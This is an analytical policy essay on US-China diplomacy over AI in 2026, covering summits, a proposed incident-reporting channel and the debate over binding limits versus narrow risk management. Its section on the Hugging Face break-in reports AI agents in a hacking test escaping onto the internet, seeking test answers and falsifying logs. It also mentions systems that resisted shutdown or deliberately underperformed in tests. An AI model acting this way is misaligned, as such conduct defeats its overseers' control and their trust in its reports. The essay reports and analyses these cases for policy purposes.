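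The two governments cooperated more easily at the United Nations while Biden was in office. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI and a Chinese one on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Each co-sponsored the other's resolution. Both texts were non-binding and left out military uses.

The Trump administration then turned against UN involvement. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the US rejected attempts by international bodies to exert central control over AI. In February 2026 the US and Paraguay cast the only votes against the proposed members of a new UN scientific panel on AI, while China voted in favour.

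Both countries endorsed a general call to action on military AI at a conference in The Hague in February 2023. China never joined the political declaration that the US launched there, and it declined the more detailed "blueprint for action" that the US endorsed in Seoul in September 2024. When the conference met again in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed its non-binding declaration, and neither the US nor China was among them. Nine months later the US Treasury Secretary announced that Trump and Xi had agreed on a rule for military AI.

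### The Beijing summit, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing in mid-May. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced on 19 May that the two presidents had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed to talks between their governments. His statement, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), included no date, agenda or delegation for the talks.

The American government emphasised commerce. The White House's 17 May fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), presented the visit as a success for American workers, farmers and industry. It also contains the phrase "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", which both governments have since used to describe the whole relationship. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists discussed the "uncertain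 promise" of the new channels for dialogue.

In July, two months after the summit, Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side at talks in September, but that the dates, participants and agenda were still undecided. These would be the first official AI talks between the two countries under Trump.

### The September talks

The talks took place in the US as part of the eighth round of US-China trade consultations. China's Commerce Ministry confirmed this on 24 September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The round also covered tariff cuts, new councils on trade and investment, and an extension of the trade truce. Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng chaired the AI session, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

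Diplomats and security officials had led the Geneva talks. Moving the talks to the trade negotiators gives them regular meetings and senior officials who report to the two presidents. But either side could also delay the AI talks to gain something on tariffs. Neither Bessent nor He commands armed forces or tests models, so other parts of both governments would have to carry out most of what the two might agree on.

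The session left the details for later. Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reprints a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that time had been very short, so the two sides planned to take up specific questions in November. The commentary suggests three of them:

- how to classify and grade AI risks, including what counts as a "major risk" or a serious loss of control;
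- which incidents each side must report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens if it fails to report;
- how to fit AI into wider exchanges between the two countries, with China participating fully and more countries being heard.

The second item goes well beyond what the governments had announced. It would turn a line of communication into a duty to report, with consequences for failing to do so. The commentary is evidence of what people close to the Chinese side wanted to discuss, but it is not evidence that the American side had accepted the agenda.

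### What the September texts contain

Xi's state visit to Washington lasted from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its account on 25 September, and China's State Council published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are nearly identical in substance. Both include a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", another exchange in the autumn, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. AI is one of the eight points in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

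The American and Chinese accounts differ slightly. The White House announced that the countries had "established" the dialogue, while the Chinese text refers to an agreement to establish it. The next exchange was to take place "by" November in the American version and "in" November in the Chinese one. The governments also seem to count the sessions of the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" differently. China's Commerce Ministry calls the September session the first, but Yeni Şafak, citing the US administration, described the November session as the inaugural one.

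The texts do not define an incident, name an office on either side, set a date for opening the channel or oblige either government to report anything. The sentences on the channel do not include the word "serious", though Bessent later used it. Each government's announcement has one sentence on the AI channel. Some news reports compared it to a nuclear hotline, but the 1963 memorandum that set up the US-Soviet hotline specified the cables and the terminals. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, who asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would sit at each end of the line.

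Analysts disagreed over how much to expect from such a limited agreement. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, but said analysts valued the new working groups, which might stop disputes from escalating. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, was less hopeful. In comments reported by VOA, he argued that these results may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is near enough to the US in AI to believe it can catch up. He still thought talks could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

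### The dispute over "super intelligence"

Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has replaced it with "super intelligence", or SI, in official American usage. The White House announced after the summit that Trump and Xi had agreed to the new term. Trump wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" it.

The Chinese Foreign Ministry did not confirm this. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, the ministry said that China "respects the US side's wording" and that all parties could discuss the matter further and seek consensus, which suggests that China had not yet agreed. Chinese official texts have continued to use the term "artificial intelligence".

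The difference in wording has little practical effect for now, because the American text uses "SI" for AI in general and the Chinese text refers to AI, so both cover today's systems. A binding agreement would need more careful wording. Researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems far beyond today's, so a government that wanted to avoid reporting a break-in by an ordinary AI agent could argue that the agent was not superintelligent.

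The episode also affects how much weight to give later American announcements. In September the White House reported an agreement that China did not confirm, and something similar happened after the next summit.

### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue in a New York speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, nine days before Trump and Xi met again. He said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences on AI. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he described the dialogue as a way to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

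Bessent also said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, which the September announcements had not mentioned. The scientists' London statement also asked for testing before release, but with common thresholds and a duty to hold back models that failed. Under Bessent's proposal, each government would tell the other how it tests models, then decide alone what to do with the results.

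Bessent also specified that the channel was for serious incidents, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that each side should be able to send prompt warnings about incidents involving its own models. That would cover an American company's AI agents breaking into a Chinese hospital. It is less clear that it would cover an attack by criminals in a third country using a Chinese open-weight model, since the Chinese government might not learn of the attack before anyone else.

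He was stating what he expected, in prepared remarks by one side. Trump had been less keen in September, when he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in that lead allowed him to approve the talks. Chan thought an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

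### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened its chip rules, and China's foreign and commerce ministries had objected.

The Chinese government published its account the same day. Global Times (2026), drawing on the state news agency Xinhua, reported Xi's view that the two countries should "strengthen communication and coordination" against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The White House had not issued its own summary when the Polish news outlet RMF24 reported on the meeting in *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026). The American account comes mainly from interviews. Trump told Fox News that both leaders wanted regulations on AI, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in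 Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent told CNBC a day later that the presidents had also agreed on military AI.

| | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Official summary on 19 November | Trump's remarks to Fox News; Bessent's interview with CNBC on 20 November |
| AI risks | The two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against them | Both leaders want regulations, with no details |
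| Human control | AI should always remain under human control | Humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes |
| Military operations | Not mentioned | AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously |
| Next step | An action plan for the relationship as a whole | No published rules or procedure for military AI |

The accounts are compatible, since someone who wants all AI under human control presumably wants military AI under human control too. But the Chinese summary describes the sentence on AI as something Xi called for, and the action plan as something the two sides agreed. According to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), the plan is meant to build the "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The report does not connect the plan to AI.

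Trump's remark about regulations is hard to reconcile with his reluctance in September unless he meant something narrow, such as an understanding between the two presidents. That would not conflict with his administration's opposition to global rules, because no international body would have a say in it. China wants such a body involved. In September Guo called the talks with Washington an "important pathway" for global AI governance and said the UN should play a central role. The two leaders could therefore both want rules but disagree about who should write them and which countries they should cover.

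### Bessent's claim about military decisions

Bessent described the military agreement in three ways in a single interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that both sides agreed nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

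The first version would change how armies and navies fight. For decades, warships have carried guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically because a human would react too slowly, and a rule covering every decision would forbid this. The narrower versions would change very little, since human commanders already order major operations. They would also leave it unclear what counts as human involvement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each attack. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

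Bessent may well have described a real exchange, since China had accepted similar language on nuclear weapons in 2024 and Xi spoke about human control at the same meeting. But it may not amount to a commitment, because the only detailed account comes from Bessent, the treasury secretary, in a television interview, and the Chinese summary contains no limit on military systems. The Shenzhen understanding covers more weapons than the Lima statement, but it rests on one side's description, whereas both governments put the Lima statement in writing.

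A firmer pledge would probably have to involve the two militaries, which already hold regular talks. A working group on crisis communications met for the fourth time in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Officers also met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November under a maritime agreement. They reviewed how both sides had applied existing rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, and chose topics for 2027. These talks have rules, a yearly review and officers responsible for them, so they are a working mechanism, which the AI dialogue is not yet. The Chinese accounts of the two meetings do not mention AI.

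Political disputes can still interrupt such arrangements. China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. A similar dispute could interrupt an AI channel when the two governments most need it.

### Did the November session take place?

It is unclear whether the next US-China dialogue on AI took place as planned. United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed a session for 27 November. It said they were preparing for it in the trade consultations, with officials meeting online and in person to settle the agenda and participants. In an opinion article for the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November, Gilad Abiri argued that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. The article's picture caption still described the next dialogue as due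 that month.

No public account of the session had emerged by early December. The governments might have cancelled it, met without an announcement, or moved it closer to the next summit. September's talks remain the only confirmed round on AI since Trump returned to office.

On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as still in development. Five days later, the same outlet reported that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert. The accounts of Shenzhen do not indicate that the presidents opened it there. Officials may already have exchanged telephone numbers for a hotline without announcing it, but a full reporting system would be harder to set up quietly, because companies would have to know which incidents to report to their own governments first.

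### Preparations for Miami

Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December, at Trump's Doral resort in Miami. China's ambassador in Seoul said on 26 November that Xi was "highly likely" to attend, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese envoy warns US-Korea alliance shouldn't become 'tool' against China* (2026).

The wider G20 is unlikely to produce rules on AI. *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July that the US had stripped down the agenda and saw the summit mainly as a setting for Trump and Xi to meet. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), on a German investor website, lists AI regulation, trade and Taiwan among the expected topics of their meeting. It relies on an earlier press report, and neither government has published an agenda confirming these topics.

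Trade has the more urgent deadline because the truce expires on 10 January 2027. Bessent's comments after Shenzhen left both the tariff cuts and the truce's future to the Miami meeting. The same negotiators handle AI, so a trade deal could help the AI talks, but trouble with the deal could draw attention away from them.

The military talks are also unfinished. Beijing disclosed after the September summit that the two armed forces were preparing a memorandum on preventing accidents. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported on 3 December that progress had been slow, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves. The memorandum concerns ships and aircraft, for which the two militaries have had rules for years, whereas an agreement on AI incidents would first have to define what counts as one.

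## The case for cooperating now

The US and China could go on quarrelling over trade, Taiwan and chips for years. Some people who work on AI want the two governments to cooperate on its dangers without waiting for relations to improve. Biden's former national security adviser, Jake Sullivan (2026), argued in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that neither country could safely race ahead without engaging the other on the grave risks.

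Those who share this view disagree about how much to ask for. Some want binding limits on the most dangerous kinds of AI development. Others want only narrow risk management, such as a way for each government to warn the other about accidents, without restricting the race.

### Binding limits

The argument for binding limits has three premises: loss of control would harm both countries, neither can prevent it alone, and influential people in China already see the danger.

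An AI system that escaped its developer could do harm far from the developer's country, because software crosses borders easily. On this view, a country gains nothing by winning the AI race if it can't control what it has built. The IDAIS scientists have made this kind of argument since their first meeting. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), which collects statements from both countries, includes their 2023 claim that "coordinated global action on AI safety research and governance is critical".

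People who doubt that AI could escape human control reject this premise. If Yann LeCun is right that the recent break-ins were engineering failures, both countries face damaging accidents but no common catastrophe, and strict limits might do them more harm than good. Nate Soares of MIRI, an American non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, thinks the case doesn't depend on certainty. He wrote that experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% or a more than 90% chance of destroying civilisation, and that if engineers disagreed like that about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it immediately. His range leaves out researchers like LeCun, but the comparison still works at lower figures, since few people would keep a bridge open if it had a 1% chance of collapse.

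The best evidence for the second premise, that neither country can prevent loss of control alone, comes from people who build AI systems. On 28 July 2026, employees of more than ten frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to Lü (2026), *超千名全球AI从业者联名请求美政府支持国际合作，建立AI“刹车”机制*, a short report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, later put the number at over 1,300.

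*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reprints the full text of the letter. Its signatories say the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, with AI systems building their own successors. Each improved system might then speed up the next, until capabilities grew faster than anyone could understand or control. The signatories argue that society may need more time, but that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone together don't yet exist. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

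Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed the letter, which OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed. Employees have little reason to ask a government to restrain their own company unless the pressure they describe is real. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported the same problem among the laboratories, none of which can slow down alone without falling behind.

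The letter is weaker evidence of what AI employees in general believe. A count from the first evening, which Mowshowitz reproduced, found 1,095 signatories from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, about 4% of the people who list those companies as their employer on LinkedIn. Half of the 1,095 worked at Anthropic.

Signing the letter didn't mean wanting a slowdown, either, as it doesn't call for a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes several doubtful signatories, including Danny Sawyer of Google, who thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response. Fortune (2026) called the wording "notably careful and slightly vague", and the Institute for Progress's *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* noted that "pacing" could cover many different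 policies. The letter supports the premise that nobody can slow down alone, but it doesn't show that its signatories want binding limits now.

Some signatories went further in their personal comments. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote that an agreement wouldn't need to start with the whole world, because the US and China "seem like all you'd need to begin with". His colleague Jason Wolfe argued that more openness at home would not end an international race. He said governments should start building the capacity for verifiable coordination now, because many experts think it plausible that AI will begin improving itself explosively within two years. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who signed, described the signatories as staff of the major Western laboratories, so the letter can't show whether Chinese developers feel the same pressure.

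Advocates can cite *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, the memo of Chinese statements that MIRI updated in October 2026, for the third premise, that influential people in China see the danger. In 2023 Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries would bring a "gray rhino", an obvious threat that people ignore.

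The most useful item in the memo is version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which gives guidance on classifying and reducing AI risks. TC260, China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, published it in September 2026. The committee wrote that AI had begun to show a self-accelerating trend, including "recursive self-improvement", and that people should watch whether it might move beyond human control. It also covered industry reports of systems that resisted shutdown or deliberately did badly in tests. The American employees had expressed the same worry two months earlier, but here it appears in technical guidance, where a government has less reason to flatter foreigners than in a speech at Davos.

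MIRI selected encouraging statements, though, and the memo doesn't argue for limits. None of the officials it quotes offered a specific restriction on Chinese laboratories. The quotations show that an American negotiator who raised loss of control in Beijing would be discussing a recognised problem. That is more than many Americans assume, but it isn't enough to support the argument for cooperating now.

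If all three premises hold, a voluntary pledge is not enough, because a company that keeps it falls behind one that doesn't. A rule that covers every frontier developer in both countries removes that disadvantage, provided each side believes the other is enforcing it. This is why the scientists ask for international red lines and a legal compact. Their allies won't wait for better relations because negotiators need time to define a limit and find ways to check it. Mowshowitz argues that governments that skip this groundwork will find it too late to coordinate, or will have to use much worse methods.

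### Narrow risk management

Kyle Chan and Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, want the two governments to begin with a system for notifying each other of incidents. This would cost little and would not require either country to slow down. Its supporters would not have to agree about the risk of extinction, since someone who regards the recent break-ins as ordinary engineering failures still has good reason to want a warning when one happens.

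The three focus on different parts of the system, according to VOA. Triolo thinks each government would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents at home. The two governments would then agree on which incidents to report to each other, and would probably need dedicated technical staff. Chan expects them to focus on incidents with severe physical or economic effects, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close. Sisson distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. If either affected the systems that control nuclear weapons, or infrastructure of similar importance, she wants both leaders to be told quickly.

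MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, prefer that the two countries exchange technical practices without negotiating. The discussions would cover cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and reliability failures, and exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. They also want each delegation to include both senior officials and technical experts.

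This advice comes from the failure of the Geneva talks in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, explains that the American side brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Carnegie wants Washington to reject any "chips for safety" deal, in which China would promise stronger safety measures in return for advanced chips.

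Leaving chips out of the talks keeps the talks from becoming a trade negotiation, but it also removes what China most wanted in Geneva. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a 2026 preview of research by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that China would take part without a concession if it feared AI incidents about as much as the US does. It cites signs that both governments share this fear: China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and the Trump administration took frontier risks more seriously after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities.

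The Chinese scholar Liu Chong has proposed that the United States and China agree on terms for AI risks and levels of response. The terms would have to come first, because two governments can't coordinate over a "serious loss of control" if one means a rogue program on a company's own servers and the other means a blackout. The levels would let them agree before a crisis how urgently to treat each kind of event.

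*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a September 2026 IAPS report by Godek and Elmgren, also proposes starting with shared definitions. The proposed body would then exchange information routinely, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Godek and Elmgren model it on the two militaries' maritime agreement, which they cite as evidence that Washington and Beijing can keep a dialogue going when meetings are regular and the scope stays narrow.

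### What the two countries' documents have in common

Much of MIRI's evidence consists of statements to foreign audiences. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares what American and Chinese institutions wrote mainly for readers at home. It covers 44 documents collected in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, standards and company papers but excluding international declarations.

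Researchers read the documents in the original languages, extracted 430 passages, and labelled each by the risk or form of governance it discussed. Two of them independently rated the overlap on each topic, then discussed their disagreements. They rated overlap "strong" if most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" if the two countries shared some ideas but differed in important ways, and "weak" if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or priorities.

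| | Strong overlap | Moderate overlap | Weak overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Too little transparency for users; unreliable systems | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; bias; lack of robustness; systems nobody can explain | Privacy |
| Governance | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and officials together | Testing models; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarking | Liability; disclosure; risk assessments; controls on inputs |

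The two countries agreed more about what could go wrong than about what to do. They agreed most about ordinary product safety, where diplomacy is least needed. They often used similar words for different concerns about dangerous capabilities. The US government asked whether AI would make a chemical or biological weapon easier to build than it already was. The state research institute CAICT tested models for hazardous chemicals as a type of illegal content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. TC260 mentioned AI-made chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 standard, then dropped the reference from a later draft.

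Siddiqui and colleagues found firmer common ground on preventing the theft of models' trained parameters. They recommended government talks on testing for security-related capabilities and on keeping advanced AI away from non-state groups, with separate talks on technical standards for commercial products. This is a stronger case for the narrow programme than for binding limits. They found some Chinese concern about self-replication and escape from human control, but far more discussion of these risks in the US.

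The comparison is now dated for both countries. Many of the American passages came from Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump later rescinded. In China, TC260 now writes about deception and self-improvement, so the overlap on loss of control is probably larger than it was in 2024. The lead author, Saad Siddiqui, works for the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS and has an interest in finding common ground. But he and his colleagues say that the topics the countries agree on aren't necessarily the most worth discussing.

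### If the agents had broken into a Chinese company

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows what an incident channel would have to do. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, one of them unreleased. The models, running as agents, found a way onto the internet and worked out that Hugging Face might hold answers to the test, according to The Decoder. Nearly 700 agents took part, and VOA, citing Reuters, reported that they falsified logs to hide their activity. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report dated the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

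Suppose the answers had seemed to be on a Chinese company's servers. Its engineers would have seen hundreds of programs breaking in and covering their tracks, and might have traced them to American computers. The break-in would have looked very much like an intelligence operation. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, wrote that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, has also cited the break-in as a reason for the two governments to keep talking.

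Companies would first have to report incidents to their own governments. For a week after the attack ended, OpenAI didn't know it had anything to report, so even a strict American reporting law could not have produced a warning. The channel would have to carry questions as well as warnings. Beijing would describe the attack and ask whether an American system was responsible, and Washington would need the power to make developers search their records within hours. The Chinese company would also have to tell its government promptly, which a business worried about its reputation might avoid.

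*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws lessons from nine systems in safety-critical industries and lists choices that each government would face, including who must report, whether near misses count, how to enforce the duty and what happens after a report. If a near-miss rule had already required OpenAI to report agents that tried to leave a test environment, American officials might have known which company to call first.

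The threshold is harder to set, because the proposals differ on whether the break-in would meet it. Triolo suggests that an autonomous agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger, and the break-in fits that description. Chan expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, and the break-in probably wouldn't count as that. Elmgren and Koh define an incident as an event that endangers life or property in a way that requires "an urgent large-scale response", and the break-in might not meet that definition either.

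The main danger between the US and China would be misreading an attack by AI agents, which could happen even if the agents did little damage. A notification threshold based only on harm would miss such cases. One that covered every intrusion by an AI agent might produce so many notices that officials stopped reading them. Response levels like those Liu Chong proposes could help, with technical staff handling routine notices and only the most serious cases going to the two presidents.

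Someone then has to answer the call, and Elmgren and Koh note that the existing US-China lines have a poor record. Calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after the US bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. The separate defence line needs 48 hours' notice, by which time the attack on Hugging Face would have been almost over. Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests models from the main American developers. On the Chinese end, the Foreign Ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration. They prefer civilian agencies because military channels are disrupted more when relations worsen, and they want staff to use the line regularly so that the first call isn't made in an emergency. Bessent and He Lifeng would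 have to bring all these agencies into their dialogue.

The last requirement is that the two sides protect what they tell each other. Triolo thinks the channel's survival during periods of tension depends on it. To persuade Beijing that the attack was an accident, Washington would have to say when it began, which computers the agents used, what they copied and whether OpenAI had stopped them. It could do this without revealing how the models work. Explaining how the agents broke in would be more awkward, because they exploited a previously unknown flaw. Describing the flaw would help China repair its systems but might also help its hackers attack others. Sharing the Chinese company's logs would likewise reveal how its network was built. The two governments would need to agree beforehand on what they could withhold and whether they could use the information for anything else, such as sanctions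 or prosecutions.

Even a well-designed channel couldn't prove that Washington was telling the truth, since a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. Elmgren and Koh exclude arguments over blame from the channel, but blame is what Beijing would most want to discuss. Regular use might help, because officials would learn whether earlier notices had proved accurate. Godek and Elmgren also propose a joint review afterwards, which would allow more time to examine the evidence. Elmgren and Koh admit that domestic reporting systems are underdeveloped in both countries, but they want work on the channel to begin now because those systems may take too long to mature.

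### Would narrow steps crowd out limits?

An incident channel helps after something has gone wrong. People who want binding limits are most afraid of an event after which nobody could regain control and a telephone call would achieve little, so they want to restrict what laboratories build. Supporters of narrow risk management reply that two governments that can't yet define an incident won't agree on which research to forbid. Limits would also bind each country's own leading companies, unlike talks about criminals and terrorists.

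Some advocates of limits worry that narrow steps could become a substitute for stronger ones. A president with a hotline to announce can claim to have dealt with AI risk, and the pressure to do more may fade. Soares makes a similar complaint about "Pacing the Frontier". He thinks its references to security measures and oversight give readers the impression that familiar methods can handle the problem, when those methods would be useless against a system that was rapidly improving itself. The record since 2024 gives some support to the worry about narrow steps. Biden and Xi's Lima statement on nuclear weapons was a narrow success, but the two governments didn't hold official talks on AI again for almost two years. The change of US president may explain the delay just as well.

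Mowshowitz also wants to go further than the letter, but he defends its modest request because people could sign it despite disagreeing about how great the danger is and whether it is time to act. Modest diplomatic steps can be defended in a similar way. No binding limit is on offer today, so an incident channel doesn't displace one, and it could produce what a limit would need, such as agreed definitions, domestic reporting and technical officials who know their counterparts. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed using the September dialogue to discuss pacing itself. The Institute for Progress recommends that the two governments use their talks to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to check compliance.

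This reply is convincing for some narrow proposals but not for others. Elmgren and Koh want their channel to remain open to a wider scope and deeper coordination, so it could lead to limits. MacCarthy and Schonander want the talks to stay a modest exchange without negotiation, and advocates of limits have good reason to fear that version. Much also depends on which incidents the governments agree to report. If they include accidents inside their own laboratories, officials will gain experience with the systems that limits would one day cover. They would gain much less from a channel reserved for attacks by criminals and terrorists.

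## The case for securing an American lead first

Dario Amodei, the Anthropic chief executive who signed "Pacing the Frontier", wants AI companies to slow down and the US to deny China the chips that would help it catch up. He links the two by arguing that democracies can safely slow down only while they are ahead.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, is less hopeful about negotiation because he thinks the rivalry limits what the two governments can agree on. Donald Trump objects to any slowdown and thinks restraint would give China the advantage. All three value an American lead, but they would use it differently.

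### A lead that buys time

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because the agents that broke into Hugging Face behaved like a fanatical group. He fears that within 6–12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. In 2023 he saw little sense in a pause because researchers could not learn much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones they had then. Now he thinks that even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

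Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". The steps need not come strictly in that order, so Washington would not have to postpone diplomacy until it has won. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes his statement that pacing AI globally "will require cooperation with China".

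The American lead matters most for the second step. Kumari (2026) notes in *AI slow down* that Amodei sees it as a limit on how far democracies can slow down by themselves. If American laboratories were a year ahead, they could spend up to a year on extra testing before a Chinese developer that hadn't slowed caught up. Amodei therefore wants the lead to be "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. He had been more pessimistic in January, when he told an audience at Davos that the US couldn't slow down because its adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026).

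A lead could also help in negotiations. A country that is behind has reason to want a joint limit, which would stop the leader from pulling further ahead. The leader also risks less by signing, because a rival that cheated would need time to overtake it. But a government confident of winning may see no reason to sign.

Amodei has kept to this combination of talks and pressure. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes American legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems improve themselves. He restates the third step as coordinating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and praises the White House for agreeing to the incident channel. He still rejects a halt to development, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

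Amodei's case depends on knowing how large the lead is. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the US can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities the lead should cover, how long it should last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. These are practical questions for a laboratory deciding how long it can safely hold back a model. Amodei also has a commercial interest, since restrictions on Chinese developers hold back Anthropic's competitors. The Indian Express noted in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown would also hurt Anthropic, though less if every American rival had to join in.

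### A relationship that can bear little more

McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, doubts that the two countries can go much further than the September agreement while China believes it can catch up. Leaders who believe that have little reason to accept limits that would keep them in second place. VOA also quotes Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, who calls a conversation about risks the "low-hanging fruit" in the short term.

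Daniel Remler, who took part in the 2024 Geneva talks for the US State Department, gave NDTV another reason to expect little. He said leaders in both countries regard AI as one of the most important areas of competition but have to weigh it against everything else, from the war in Iran to rare earths. The Chinese scholar Zhu Feng of Nanjing University was also doubtful about the Shenzhen meeting, saying in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that summits would not change America's basic choice to compete.

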